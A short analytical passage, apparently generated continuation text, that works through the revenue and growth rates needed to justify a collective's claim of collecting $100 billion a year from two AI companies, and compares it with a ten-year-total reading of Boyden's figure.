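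By November, $100 billion a year looked less extreme because the companies had grown. To collect that much, the collective would need AI revenue of $286 billion at a 35% share, or $667 billion at 15%. To reach those totals from $108 billion in three years, revenue would have to grow by 38% or 84% a year. These rates are only somewhat higher than those needed to match display advertising, so Mather's projection gave the collective a way to calculate roughly the number it was already using.

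The claim is much easier to defend if Boyden meant a total over ten years. That would average $10 billion a year, about 9% of what the two companies earn now, and the percentage would fall if they kept growing.
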